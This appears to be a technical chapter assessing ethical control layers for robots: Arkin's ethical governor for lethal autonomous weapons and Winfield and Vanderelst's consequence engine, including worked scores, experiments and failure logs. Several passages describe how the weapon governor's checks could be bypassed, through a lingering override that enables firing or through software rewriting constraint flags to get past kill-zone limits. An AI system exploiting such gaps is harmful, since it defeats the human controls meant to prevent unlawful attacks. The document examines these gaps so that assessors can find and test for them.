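| Fire | On | Weapons disabled |

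If G is the governor's permission and O is the override, the weapons are enabled when G ⊕ O is true, which means that exactly one of the two is true. The override therefore reverses whatever the governor has decided, which could be dangerous if that decision changes while the override is on. Suppose that the governor permits an attack on a convoy and the operator uses the override to stop it. The aircraft keeps following, the convoy takes refuge beside a cemetery, and the governor switches to "do not fire". If the override is still on, the weapons are now enabled, although the operator has tried to stop the attack and the governor has forbidden it.

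Arkin and colleagues clearly didn't intend this. An override to force an attack still needed two people, and the operator had to tick off each constraint that the attack would violate. A careful programmer would therefore cancel an old override whenever the governor's setting changed. But the table doesn't specify how long an override lasts, so an assessor should check this. The researchers also suggested that it might be wise to omit the power to force an attack. The formula could then be G ∧ ¬O, which enables the weapons only if the governor permits the attack and nobody has stopped it, so a forgotten override could no longer cause an attack.

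If people can still force a robot to attack, Arkin and colleagues no longer counted it as autonomous once someone had done so. They classed it as an extension of the soldier and held that the people who overrode it must accept all responsibility for what it does.

The active flag on each constraint lets planners select the rules for a mission and lets operators record an override. Switching off the landmark prohibition has the same effect on the governor's decision as removing every cemetery from the map. The researchers wanted the system to keep warning operators about violations even after an override, so another part of the software would have to keep checking the constraints that were switched off.

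The two-key rule covers changes to the laws of war, but the published descriptions don't set out an equally strict rule for every flag in short-term memory. An assessor should find out which programs can write to those flags. If the planning software can, the robot could get past the kill-zone boundary by changing a flag, which would be much easier than chasing a convoy across it.

### Learning from harm

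One component, the *ethical adaptor*, responds to what the robot has already done. In his final report to the Army Research Office, Arkin described how it uses "affective functions", computed stand-ins for emotions such as guilt, to adapt the robot's behaviour after an unethical action. It can change the explicit set of constraints so that the robot becomes more restrained. Arkin and colleagues specified that changes due to learning should not take effect during a mission and that the operator must receive an explanation of them before the next mission.

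An adaptor of this kind can make a second accident less likely, but it can't prevent the first, because it reacts only after some harm has occurred. It could also restrict the wrong behavior. If an aircraft's low pass sends people running into the path of a bomb, the adaptor might restrict the use of that bomb and leave the low passes alone. An attack on the chased convoy might not trigger it at all. The attack broke no constraint, and if it killed only enemy soldiers, it wouldn't count as unethical by the governor's criteria, so the aircraft could do the same thing on its next mission.

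### Is the present state enough?

There is a good case for Arkin's approach. A hospital needs protection from a bomb regardless of how the enemy came to be beside it, and a rule about the present situation protects it without an investigation. An assessor can also check "Target Within Killzone" against a map. To establish that the aircraft drove the convoy into the zone, the software would have to estimate where the drivers would have gone otherwise, and this estimate could easily be less reliable than anything else on the blackboard. Finally, the governor holds fire by default, so the robot doesn't shoot if its own movements trigger a prohibition, for example by driving soldiers into a cemetery.

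This defence works well for prohibitions that protect a place or a person. It is weaker for conditions that help permit an attack, such as the target being inside the kill zone or identified as a combatant. When the robot makes one of those conditions true, or makes a prohibition's condition false, it moves closer to firing. An assessor with limited time should therefore start by looking for ways the robot could bring about those conditions.

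The debate about responsibility bears on the same weakness. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the operator of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do, so holding the operator responsible would be unjust. He called this the responsibility gap. Sparrow made a similar objection to fully autonomous weapons, arguing that blaming the commanding officer for a robot's war crime would be unfair to both the officer and the victims. Human Rights Watch also raised the question of accountability.

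Arkin and colleagues replied to Matthias that they did not advocate machine learning that people can't inspect in any of the ethical components. The adaptor's changes are explicit, and the operator learns of them in advance. They also pointed out that investigators could examine a robot's stored beliefs, so responsibility would return to the people who designed, deployed and commanded it.

The reply is convincing about the rules, but an operator can know every constraint in the governor and still not foresee which facts the robot will create. The reply also applies only to the ethical components, so the controller that proposes the low passes could be a learning system of the kind that worried Matthias. After an attack on the chased convoy, investigators who examined the governor's beliefs would find that it had correctly identified an enemy convoy inside the kill zone, but they would need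 another record to learn how the convoy got there.

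## How Winfield's consequence engine decides that a rule applies

Winfield's consequence engine compares the predicted results of the robot's possible moves and applies its ethical rule only if the robot's choice makes a difference to the people nearby. Arkin's governor, which checks current facts, never reviewed the low passes over the convoy. The engine would simulate those passes like any other move, but it would predict their result only if the convoy crossed the kill-zone boundary before the simulation ended.

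### One cycle of the engine

Winfield and colleagues ran the 2014 version on wheeled robots called e-pucks. Each cycle has five steps.

1. The *object tracker-localiser* supplies the positions and headings of the robot and of anyone else in the arena. The simulation starts from these.
2. The *internal simulator* takes one possible next action and plays it forward. It contains a model of the world with some physics, a model of the robot and of the others, and, as Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, explains, an exact copy of the robot's real controller.
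3. The *action evaluator* scores the predicted outcome for danger, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). It gives the robot one score and each person another.
4. Once the engine has simulated every action, the *safety/ethical logic* compares the scores and applies the rule.
5. The robot's own *action selection* receives the weighted actions and picks one.

The evaluator deals only with physical consequences, and the ethics are confined to the safety/ethical logic, so a developer could replace the rule without changing the simulator. According to Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014), the rule might define a "bad" outcome as one that is unsafe, unethical, or not allowed by a standard such as ISO 13482.

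### Four actions and one rule

In Winfield and colleagues' worked example of the rule, a robot and a human are both approaching a hole, and the robot has four possible next actions. If the robot turned right, it would collide with the human at low speed, which the evaluator scores as 4 for both of them.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
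| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe under all of the robot's actions, the rule outputs the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it outputs the actions with the least unsafe outcome for the human.

In the example, the human's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. They are not all equal, so the second branch applies and the logic outputs "ahead right", the action with the lowest score. The robot passes over two actions that were perfectly safe for it and heads for a collision.

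Write h(a) for the danger to the human if the robot takes action a. The triggering condition is then

h(a) ≠ h(b) for at least one pair of actions a and b

and the verdict is to choose an action for which h(a) is lowest. Each h(a) already includes the effect of a, so nobody can evaluate the condition without working out what the robot itself would bring about. Standing still is one of the actions, and the evaluator scores it in the same way as the others. That takes care of harm through inaction without a separate rule. It also takes care of Susan Calvin's falling weight, since standing still would score worse for the man than catching it.

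Danger alone does not trigger the rule, as some other patterns of scores show.

| Human's scores (left, ahead, right, still) | Situation | Actions the rule outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Nobody is in danger | Those safe for the robot |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | The human falls whatever the robot does | Those safe for the robot |
| 10, 10, 4, 10 | Only an interception helps | Ahead right |
| 0, 0, 4, 0 | The robot itself is the only danger | Any except ahead right |

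The last two rows correspond to the two halves of Asimov's First Law. A single comparison covers both the case where the robot must step in and the case where it must keep out of the way.

The last row also shows that the second branch has no step for choosing the safest option for the robot when several are equally good for the human. If the robot's own scores are the same as before, "ahead" takes it into the hole, but "ahead" is still among the outputs because it does the human no harm. A developer implementing the rule would need to add a step to choose between these options.

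In his 2025 account Winfield also describes "ahead right" as the action with the lowest combined score. That is true in the example, where the totals are 10, 20, 8 and 10, but choosing the lowest total is a different rule from the printed one. If a collision scored 6 for each party instead of 4, a robot following the printed rule would still choose the collision, because 6 is better for the human than 10. A robot that added the scores would stand still or turn left and let the human fall, because the collision would total 12 and those actions total 10. An assessor should find out which of the two rules the software contains.

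### Thirty actions every half second

The engine has to finish before its predictions go out of date. It ran a fresh cycle every 0.5 seconds, and the simulator, an open-source program called Stage, ran at about 600 times real time. That allowed about 300 seconds of simulated movement per cycle. The team set the simulation horizon at 10 seconds, which left room for about 30 actions:

number of actions × horizon = cycle time × simulator speed
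30 × 10 s = 0.5 s × 600

A longer horizon would have meant fewer actions. At 20 seconds, the engine could have compared only about 15.

Each simulation covers 10 seconds, in which the proxy human travels about 0.7 metres and the ethical robot at most 1 metre. (The paper also lists a top speed of 1 metre per second, which must be ten times too high if these distances are right.) While the proxy human is more than about 0.7 metres from the hole, every simulation ends before it falls, all the proxy human's scores are the same, and the rule does not apply. The time limit is therefore part of the triggering condition, and the engine tests whether the robot's choice will matter to someone within the next 10 seconds.

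The list of actions also limits the condition. The four moves in the example were for illustration. On the real robots, an action was a point on the floor to drive to, and covering the whole arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres would have exceeded the budget. The team therefore divided a square metre around the hole and the goal into a grid of 6 by 5 points, some of them inside the hole. The engine could not consider a rescue that required driving anywhere else.

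### What ran on the e-puck robots

The team had 30 actions to score instead of four, so it needed an automatic method and used *potential functions*. A potential function gives every point on the floor a number, and the robot moves towards the lowest numbers. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) confirm in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* that the ethical choice on the e-pucks was based on these functions.

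The software scored each point on a grid by adding two functions. One drew the robot towards its goal. The other was stronger and favoured points that brought the robot closer to a proxy human in danger, but it stayed at zero unless the simulation showed that danger was imminent. The software then adjusted the totals for the danger that the simulation predicted for each robot.

Winfield and colleagues treat the result as equivalent to the human's column in the table, and in their experiments it probably was. But the printed rule applies when the robot's choice makes a difference, whereas the second potential function switches on when somebody is in danger. Winfield and colleagues don't specify whether danger under a single simulated action is enough to switch it on. If a fall is unavoidable, the printed rule lets the robot continue its errand, while the potential function could still pull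 it towards the hole.

In the worked example, the robot has no instruction to approach anyone and chooses to intercept by comparing four outcomes. For the e-pucks, the programmers had already built into the potential function the assumption that moving towards someone in danger helps. They considered the second function "not strictly necessary" but used it because it made the robot react significantly faster, so the trials tested the simulation and this assumption together.

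### Two trials with a virtual hole

The hole was a 60-centimetre square on the arena floor that existed only in software. In the first trial the ethical robot was alone, and its goal lay on the far side of the hole, so the goal function by itself would have driven it straight in. The engine penalised destinations that led into the hole, and the robot went round it in every run.

The second trial added the proxy human, another e-puck with a much simpler program. It drove straight ahead and used its infrared sensors to avoid obstacles, but it could not detect the hole. In a typical run, the engine predicted at 4.0 seconds that the proxy human would fall. The ethical robot had intercepted it by 5.6 seconds and reached its own goal at 14.8 seconds. The ethical robot succeeded in every run, though the paper doesn't give the number of runs. It was less successful in a third trial, with two proxy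 humans in danger at once.

The ethical robot rescues the proxy human without pushing or carrying it. According to Winfield and colleagues, the robot triggers the proxy human's own collision avoidance. The evaluator's score of 4 stands for a collision, but none took place because the proxy human swerved first. The swerve that keeps the proxy human out of the hole is a reflex that the experimenters gave it.

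A pedestrian looking at a phone has no such dependable reflex. She might stop, or she might step around the robot and walk into the hole. The trial is good evidence that a simple robot can predict a fall and get there in time, but much weaker evidence that getting there would save a person.

The engine's forecasts were also rough, because they projected the proxy human's current heading and speed forward, and real robots wander. The engine made up for much of this by replacing the forecast every half second with a new one based on freshly measured positions, so the error shrank as the two robots approached each other.

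### Rebuilding the engine for humanoid robots

The e-pucks were poor stand-ins for people, so the group changed to NAO robots, small humanoids that can speak and gesture. The two robots had almost nothing in common, and according to Winfield (2015), in *Towards ethical robots*, Dieter Vanderelst rebuilt the engine from scratch. The paper on this version appeared online in 2017 and in a journal issue dated May 2018, so other authors cite it under either year.

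The robots walked in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres with two small tables, A and B, either of which could be the dangerous one. The ethical robot's top speed was about 8 centimetres per second and the proxy human's about 3, so the ethical robot had time to catch up. The cycle ran about once a second.

The software began by inferring where the proxy human was going. It measured the angle between the proxy human's gaze and the direction of each table, and took the table with the smaller angle to be the goal. This worked because the experimenters had programmed the robots to turn their heads towards their goals, whereas people often look elsewhere while they walk.

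Next, the controller listed the ethical robot's options, which were the two tables and three evenly spaced points along the proxy human's predicted path. It dropped any point that the ethical robot could not reach before the proxy human, and if the proxy human was standing still it listed only the tables. In *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), a preprint of the same work, a module inside the ethical layer supplied the options and could search for more if the existing ones all turned out badly. The preprint gives the example of a factory robot that would always include stopping someone who was approaching dangerous equipment among its options, whether or not its ordinary controller had proposed it.

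The simulation became simpler. It moved both robots along straight lines at their estimated speeds and assumed they would stop if they came within half a metre of each other. It ran until the robots stopped or reached their destinations, with no 10-second limit, so the layer could respond to danger at the end of a long walk, provided the walk was straight.

### From distance to a score

Vanderelst and Winfield replaced the danger scores of 0, 4 and 10 with a smooth measure of safety. If an option would leave a robot d metres from the dangerous table, its safety is

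S(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from near 0 to near 1. The 10 sets how steeply the curve rises, and 0.25 metres is its midpoint. They chose both values arbitrarily and reported that other values gave qualitatively similar results.

| Predicted distance from danger | Safety |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.08 |
| 0.25 m | 0.50 |
| 0.36 m | 0.75 |
| 0.50 m | 0.92 |
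| 1.00 m | More than 0.99 |

The layer calculates S_h for the proxy human and S_r for the ethical robot. It also records obedience, O, which is 1 if the option carries out an order, −1 if it disregards one, and 0 if there is no order. The desirability D of an option is then

D = S_h, if S_h is 0.75 or less
D = S_r + 0.75 × O, if S_h is more than 0.75

The multiplication in the second line is an inference from the experiments. If the formula subtracted 0.75 instead, an interception that disregarded an order would score −0.75 at best, and the robot would have let the proxy human walk into danger. In the fourth experiment, the robot intercepted the proxy human.

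The threshold of 0.75 corresponds to a predicted distance of about 0.36 metres. If an option would leave the proxy human closer to the danger than that, the layer considers nothing else about the option. Otherwise, it considers only the robot's own safety and any order. As in 2014, the condition depends on what the robot does, because S_h has a separate value for each option. But the layer now tests each option separately and then compares the scores, instead of using a single test of whether the rule applies to the situation.

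The formula does not always put the human's safety first, because the layer ranks scores from both sides of the threshold together even though they measure different things. Suppose the proxy human has ordered the robot to go elsewhere. An interception that leaves the proxy human 0.3 metres from the danger scores 0.62, but one that stops it a full metre away scores at most 0.25, because the penalty for disobedience then applies. The robot would choose the less safe rescue. The experiments may never have produced such a pair of options, since the proxy human usually halts half a metre short of a robot standing in its way, but a developer who reused the formula in a busier setting could well encounter one.

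### Four experiments on Asimov's laws

Asimov's Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. His Third Law requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Vanderelst and Winfield designed four experiments to check these priorities. They used the same code in all four and changed only the robots' goals, the orders and which table was dangerous. The scores below are calculated from the formula for typical positions. They assume that the interception happens far enough from the danger to be safe for both robots.

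| Experiment | Set-up | Scores of the main options | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | Robot starts out for B, which is dangerous; proxy human stands still | A: 1.00; B: 0.08 | Went to A |
| 2. Obedience | The same, but the proxy human orders it to B | A: 0.25; B: 0.83 | Went to B |
| 3. Human safety | Proxy human walks to A, which is dangerous; robot starts out for B | Intercept: 1.00; B: 0.08 | Intercepted, then went to B |
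| 4. Safety against an order | The same, but the proxy human orders it to B | Intercept: 0.25; B: 0.08 | Intercepted, then went to B |

The robot behaved as the laws require in all four experiments. In experiment 3 it ended up closer to the danger than the proxy human, so it accepted a risk to make the rescue. The 2016 preprint adds a control for experiment 4, in which table A was safe and table B dangerous. There the robot obeyed the order and walked to B. It therefore disobeyed only when the proxy human's safety required it.

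The four experiments are more a demonstration than a statistical test. The plots show five runs of each, and the team had written the formula for the situations it tested.

The layer overrides the robot's current goal only if the best option leads by at least 0.2, which prevents the robot from switching back and forth over small differences. The journal paper describes this margin as the gap between the best option and the next best. On that description, the layer should not have acted in experiment 4, where the interception leads by only about 0.17. The same problem would have arisen in experiment 3, because two good interception points would score almost the same.

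In the preprint, the margin is the gap between the best option and the worst, which fits the results better. The worst option in experiment 4, walking to the dangerous table against the order, could score as low as −0.67, well over 0.2 below the interception's score. Anyone who rebuilds the layer should take the margin and the desirability formula from the code, which Vanderelst and Winfield released with their data.

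### The case for simulating instead of reasoning

Vanderelst and Winfield compared logic-based layers such as Arkin's to "Good Old-Fashioned AI", which programs intelligence as the manipulation of symbols. They drew instead on the *simulation theory of cognition*, which holds that thinking uses the same mental processes as acting, with the movements suppressed. On this view, someone who wonders whether a shelf will hold a heavy box mentally rehearses putting it there. Vanderelst and Winfield also cited evidence that people weigh no more than two or three strategies at a time, and took this as a sign that a robot could manage with a short list of options.

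Human thinking is a weak reason to build a robot the same way, because a person's two or three options come from years of experience, while a programmer supplied the NAO's. A better reason is that a simulation can predict correctly in a situation nobody foresaw, so designers don't have to list every hazard in advance. A sceptical journalist for Elektor's *ethical robots and robot ethics* suggested to Winfield that nobody could hard-code a response to every situation. He replied that his group hard-coded only the choice between alternatives, not the thousands of situations in which a robot might find itself.

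The consequence engine has a real advantage over the governor because no one had to write a term for "about to be intercepted a metre from the hole". In the governor, a programmer had to write "Target In Proximity of a Cultural Landmark" as a term and decide when it was true. But someone must still hard-code the engine's dangerous places, its threshold and what counts as harm. The engine can also predict only the harms its simulator models, so with no model of electricity it would predict that a man reaching for a live cable was safe.

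Vanderelst and Winfield say their layer can be used elsewhere only if the ethics can be expressed as a score for predicted outcomes and those outcomes can be predicted well enough. Their example in the preprint is a robot that reminds a patient to take her medicine and must decide whether to accept a refusal. It should keep reminding her as long as the predicted harm of a missed dose, or the benefit of taking it, is above a threshold. This example meets both requirements, but the prediction would come from a health worker or a database, and the robot would simulate nothing. Simulation seems best suited to harm that follows from movement. In the journal paper, they offered it as an addition to logical methods and did not claim that it should replace them.

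### What the experimenters supplied

In both versions, cameras around the arena tracked reflective markers on the robots and sent their positions to a computer, so the robots did not rely on their own sensors. The e-puck's engine ran on a laptop connected by WiFi because the robot's own processor was not powerful enough. Winfield and colleagues programmed the world model in advance, so the robot could not have responded if someone had moved the hole or dug another. These shortcuts are reasonable for a first demonstration, but they mean that the experiments, like Arkin's simulated attacks, tested the decision with the facts already supplied.

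The danger was also hypothetical. The NAO robots' collision detection stopped them half a metre from either table, which is 92 per cent safe on the layer's own curve. The simulation did not account for this and predicted that the proxy human would walk all the way to the table. Without an interception, the proxy human would have stopped at a distance the layer already treated as safe.

The largest substitution was using a robot in place of a person. Vanderelst and Winfield thought that a good enough model of a human might be the hardest part of the layer to build. Their model assumes that the person walks straight to a goal, is less safe closer to the danger, stops within half a metre of the robot, and wants orders followed. The robot standing in for the person fitted these assumptions because the same team had programmed it. They argued that a practical model only needs to cover the robot's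 own job, and cited a shop robot that predicts when to approach a customer and a nursing robot that estimates a patient's comfort while lifting her. Both examples are encouraging, but neither involves predicting whether a stranger will stop when a robot steps in front of her. In 2025 Winfield wrote that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use and that none seemed likely for some years.

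## Checking the engine against the robot's own earlier moves

The consequence engine predicts how the robot's next move will affect people nearby, but it keeps no record of the robot's earlier moves. Each cycle starts from the current positions. If the robot has driven too far away to help someone, the engine treats that distance as given, much as the governor does with a convoy's presence in the kill zone.

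### When no action can help

If a human will fall into the hole whatever the robot does, the published rule treats every action as "equally safe" for the human, so the robot returns to its default behaviour. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) states more plainly that the ethical robot acts when it anticipates that a proxy human is in danger and that it can itself intervene.

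But whether the robot can intervene depends on where it is, and it has usually driven there itself. Under this rule, a robot that has moved out of reach has no duty to help, just like one that was never close enough.

In the humanoid version by Vanderelst and Winfield, the controller discards unreachable interception points before the simulation starts. If it discards all of them, the robot can choose from at most the two tables. Walking to either will usually leave the proxy human at the dangerous table, with a safety score of about 0.08. Neither option leads by the 0.2 the layer needs to override the current goal, so the robot carries on with its errand, as it would under the 2014 rule.

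This filter is stricter than the layer's simulation, in which both robots stop once they are within half a metre of each other. At 8 centimetres per second, a robot that would reach an interception point 6 seconds late is only 48 centimetres from it when the proxy human gets there. That is close enough to stop the proxy human, but the filter has already discarded the point. If no later point is available, the layer gives up a rescue that its simulator would have predicted to succeed.

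The humanoid experiments could hardly have shown a case where the robot was too far away to intervene in time. A proxy human one metre from the dangerous table needed about 33 seconds to reach it. In that time the ethical robot could walk about 2.7 metres, and the arena was only 3 metres long.

A robot might also drop someone from the calculation by moving away. In the group's corridor experiment, a safety test in which one robot with an engine had to get past five robots without one, the engine modelled only the robots within an "attention radius". If a developer used this shortcut in an ethical layer, a robot that moved far enough away would stop simulating the human, and the rule would have no scores to compare.

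### An example with the e-pucks' speeds

In this constructed case, the robot moves at 0.1 metres per second and the human at 0.07, the speeds implied by the distances that Winfield and colleagues published. The engine simulates 10 seconds ahead. The human is heading straight for a hole 1.05 metres away and will reach it in 15 seconds. The robot is 0.7 metres from the point at the edge of the hole where it could intercept her, and its errand leads directly away from that point.

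In 10 seconds the human covers only 0.7 metres, so every simulation ends before she falls. The engine predicts no danger, and the robot continues with its errand. After 5 seconds she is 0.7 metres from the hole, and the simulations include her fall for the first time. By then the robot is 1.2 metres from the interception point and can cover only 1.0 metre in the remaining 10 seconds.

| Moment | Human to hole | Robot to interception point | Human's danger scores | Rule's output |
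|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.05 m | 0.7 m | 0 for every action | Default |
| After 5 s, robot has followed its errand | 0.70 m | 1.2 m | 10 for every action | Default |
| After 5 s, robot has waited | 0.70 m | 0.7 m | Lower for intercepting, 10 for the rest | Intercept |

If the robot had waited, it would have reached the point in 7 seconds, with 3 seconds to spare. Yet it never broke the rule, because the human's scores were equal in every cycle. At first she was not in danger within the horizon, and later the robot could no longer save her.

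The robot could even have spent some time on its errand. If it drives away for *s* seconds and then turns back, it arrives in time as long as

0.7 + 0.1*s* ≤ 0.1 × (15 − *s*)

so *s* can be at most 4. The engine's first warning comes after 5 seconds, which is 1 second too late.

A horizon of 11 seconds would have given the warning just in time, and the engine could still have compared about 27 of its 30 actions. But 11 seconds would not always be enough, because the arena's diagonal was about 2.8 metres and a robot that might be anywhere in it would need about 28 seconds' warning. With a horizon that long, the engine could compare only about 10 actions per cycle, and its assumption that people travel in straight lines would be much less reliable.

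Simulating a single action further ahead also makes the robot intervene too early. The engine simulates each action as though the robot would continue it throughout. With a 15-second horizon, the engine would predict at the start that driving away leads to a fall, and the rule would send the robot to intercept at once, although it had 4 seconds to spare. The software would have to simulate sequences of moves to find the plan of driving away and then turning back.

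The rule also treats a rescue that is predicted to fail narrowly as if it had no chance of success. In the example, the robot would be 2 seconds late, so it would still arrive in time if the human slowed from 0.07 to 0.058 metres per second. Setting off anyway would give the robot some chance of saving her, but continuing its errand would take it further away with every cycle. The potential function used on the e-pucks might have made them set off.

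It would be unfair to expect a passing delivery robot to wait beside everyone who might walk towards a hole. The case for waiting is stronger for a robot stationed there to keep people out. The printed rule has no term for a robot's job, so it would let both leave.

The gap has also appeared in a case that nobody constructed to expose it. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* describes a simplified grid model of the group's experiment in which the robot's first move left one of two humans out of reach.

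### Two people heading for the hole

In some runs of the group's trial with two proxy humans, the robot missed a rescue because of its own movements. Both proxy humans started facing the hole, at the same distance from it. The ethical robot's start and goal were the same as in the earlier trials. Winfield and colleagues added this trial because they felt that the paper needed more than a robot that worked, and they arranged it so that the robot would detect both dangers at about the same time.

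| Proxy humans rescued | Runs (of 33) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Neither | 14 | 42% |

The robot therefore saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs. With only 33 runs, the true rate of saving none could plausibly be from about 27 to 59 per cent.

Winfield and colleagues say that the robot clearly had time to rescue one of the two proxy humans in the failed runs. The published snapshots support this. In the trial with a single proxy human, the robot completed the interception within 1.6 seconds of the engine's warning. In one failed run with two proxy humans, the robot had detected both dangers by 5.7 seconds and missed its chance nearly 5 seconds later, at about 10.5 seconds. The comparison is rough because the distances differed.

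Winfield and colleagues studied the videos and found that the robot failed because it "dithers". It starts towards one proxy human, almost immediately detects the danger to the other and changes course, and loses so much time that it reaches neither. They attributed the successes to noise. The robots never started at exactly the same place and moment, so in some runs the engine detected one danger before the other and the robot happened to complete that rescue. In the three double rescues, it saved one proxy human so quickly that it had just enough time to reach the other.

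In the failed run, the robot turned back towards its goal once it was too late to save anyone, as the printed rule would have required. Its own changes of course had used up the time in which it had a duty to act.

The printed rule refers to "the human", so a developer has to decide how to combine two people's scores. The next table uses the original danger scores of 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall.

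| Action | Danger to H | Danger to H2 | Sum | Score of the worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept H | 4 | 10 | 14 | 10 |
| Intercept H2 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| Continue to goal | 10 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

If the developer adds the scores, as *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* does, the two rescues tie and both are better than continuing. If the developer instead uses only the score of whoever is worse off, which may seem more cautious, all three actions score 10. The robot then treats the people as "equally safe" under every action and ignores them both.

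Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the proxy humans, partly because they thought ethicists should decide on one. Deng (2015), in *The Robot's Dilemma*, wrote that fixing the dithering would require extra rules for such choices, and asked whether the robot should save an adult or a child first. But a robot can stop dithering without settling the ethical question of whose life has priority, by tossing a coin and then finishing the rescue it has started. A reader who commented on the group's account pointed out that Asimov had already thought of this. In his novel *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot that judges two harms to be exactly equal chooses at random and keeps to its choice.

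### How much the repeated evaluation contributes

Winfield (2025), in notes for a talk, attributes the dithering to the engine running continuously, which lets the robot change its decision every half second. Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, defines dithering more generally as switching between goals so rapidly that little or no progress is made on either. Her example is an early computer running two programs that each needed most of its memory, so it spent most of its time swapping them in and out.

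The e-pucks had many chances to do the same. If the grid of destinations ran from edge to edge of its square metre, neighbouring points were 20 or 25 centimetres apart, so the robot needed 2 to 2.5 seconds to drive from one to the next. The engine ran four or five times on the way.

Repetition is probably only part of the explanation. Half a second of driving towards one proxy human brings the robot up to 5 centimetres closer, which should make that rescue score slightly better in the next cycle. Repeated evaluation should therefore tend to confirm the choice unless something outweighs those 5 centimetres, as errors in the predicted paths could.

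The scoring itself may also have contributed. The potential function that drew the robot to its goal was proportional to distance. Winfield and colleagues don't give the form of the one that drew it towards people in danger, but suppose it was proportional to distance too. For any destination on the straight line between the two proxy humans,

distance to H + distance to H2 = distance between H and H2

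so every destination on that line gets the same total. Tiny changes in the measurements would then determine which one scored best, and the winner could be a point in the middle from which the robot could save neither. This would fit the paper's description of a failed run, in which the robot tries to rescue both at once. Evaluating only once would not solve this problem, because the engine might send the robot to the middle and keep it there.

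The engine's successes also depend on repeated evaluation. Fresh forecasts corrected the errors in the trial with one proxy human, and a robot that never reconsidered could not have gone on to a second rescue. But Winfield and colleagues attribute the chance rescues partly to the engine running only twice per second, which gave the robot time to start moving before the next evaluation. A faster computer might therefore make the dithering worse.

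A related experiment produced repeated changes of course with nobody in danger. Two robots approached each other like pedestrians on a pavement. Each had its own engine, which predicted that the other robot would keep going straight. They usually passed without trouble, but Robohub's *The pedestrian experiment* (2018) reports that in 10–20% of simulated trials they fell into a "dance", turning into each other's path and having to turn again. In one trial, each robot turned five times before they passed, and the researchers were still trying to work out how the impasse ended. Frequent evaluation and a poor forecast can evidently cause this kind of indecision without any ethical dilemma.

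The 33 runs can't show how much of the 42 per cent failure rate came from the engine repeating its evaluation, because it ran at the same rate in all of them. A tester could repeat the trial with different cycle times, or make the robot keep to its first choice until the rescue succeeded or became impossible. If there was time to save one proxy human in every failed run, keeping to a well-chosen first target could have prevented all 14 failures.

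### What the switching margin cures

Vanderelst and Winfield call their 0.2 margin *hysteresis*, an engineering term for a system's resistance to changing its state. Such a margin would normally be a new option's lead over the one already under way. In the journal paper it is the lead over the next best option, and in the preprint it is the lead over the worst.

These margins produce different behaviour when two people are in danger. The published formula covers only one person, so suppose a developer has extended it to score either rescue at 0.50 and continuing the errand at 0.08.

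| The best option must lead | Robot still on its errand | Robot already heading for one person |
|---|---|---|
| The next best option | Continues its errand | Keeps going, if the layer retains the last target it set |
| The worst option | Starts a rescue | May switch in any cycle |
| The option under way | Starts a rescue | Keeps going unless the other rescue leads by 0.2 |

The journal's margin could prevent dithering once a rescue has begun, but if two rescues were equally good, the robot would begin neither. The preprint's margin lets the robot begin but doesn't prevent it from switching between the two. Requiring a new option to beat the one under way by a margin avoids both problems, provided that the scores don't favour a useless point between the two rescues.

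The group later repeated the dilemma with humanoid robots. *Could we make a moral machine?* (Winfield, 2016) includes a video of it captioned "our indecisive robot can save them both". The caption suggests the robot still hesitated but had enough time to recover, though one video doesn't give a success rate.

None of these margins would help the robot that drove out of reach, because they compare current scores, and in the worked example the human's scores were equal in every cycle.

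### Recognising the failures in logged data

To detect the out-of-reach failure, a tester needs a record of each cycle that includes the positions of everyone in the arena, every person's score under every action, any options the software discarded, and the destination it chose. A log of the rule's output is not enough, because the output is "default" throughout.

| Failure | Pattern in the log | Test to confirm it |
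|---|---|---|
| Robot moves out of reach before the warning | A person's scores change from all safe to all dangerous without ever differing between actions; in the later version, interception points disappear as the robot moves away | Replay the run with the robot waiting instead of moving away, and see whether a rescue becomes possible |
| Duty lapses during a rescue | Scores differ between actions for several cycles, then all become equally dangerous (after a successful rescue they become equally safe) | Replay the run with the robot keeping to its first rescue |
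| Robot dithers | The destination alternates between people; the robot drives a long way but gets little closer to either | Lengthen the cycle or hold the first choice |
| Robot heads between two people | The destination stays between them, with few changes of course | Remove one person and see whether the robot rescues the other |
| Margin prevents a rescue | The best option scores far above the current one, but the layer doesn't override it because another option is close behind | Remove the close competitor and see whether the layer acts |
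| Person drops out of the simulation | The tracking system has the person's position, but the engine has no scores for them | Enlarge the attention radius and replay the run |

A robot that changes course may be dithering, or it may be right to turn because a person has turned. In the second case, the log should show the new destination scoring well above the old one.

If a robot has moved out of reach, the replay must start from a moment when it was still within reach. In the worked example, the warning comes after 5 seconds. If the tester makes the robot wait from the 4-second mark, it is 1.1 metres from the interception point when the warning comes, still too far away to arrive in time. If it waits from the 3-second mark, it is 1.0 metre away and arrives just in time. A tester should therefore replay the run from several earlier moments before concluding that nobody could have been saved.

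## Checking robots that influence what people do

Many ethical rules depend on what a person is about to do, and a robot can change that by signalling or speaking to her. In the group's rescue trials, the robot relied on the proxy human's reflex to swerve whenever something got in its way. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, built a layer that also predicts how the robot's gestures will change where a person intends to go.

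### A game with two buttons

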